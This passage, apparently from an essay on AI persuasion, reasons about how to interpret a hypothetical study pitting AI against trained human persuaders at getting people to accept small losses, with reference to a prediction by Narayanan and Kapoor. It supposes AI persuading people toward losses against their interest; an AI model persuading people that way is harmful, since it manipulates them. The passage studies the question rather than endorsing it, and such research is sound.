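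If the AI clearly beat the trained persuaders, the second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be wrong, at least for small losses. If the two sides did equally well, both might have reached the limit of what people will accept, or AI might still be improving and only briefly at the human level. Repeating the study with stronger systems would help show which. If very different systems kept failing with the same share of people, conversation alone probably could not persuade those people. No ethics committee would allow the experiment with someone's life savings, so we still wouldn't know whether the results hold for large losses.
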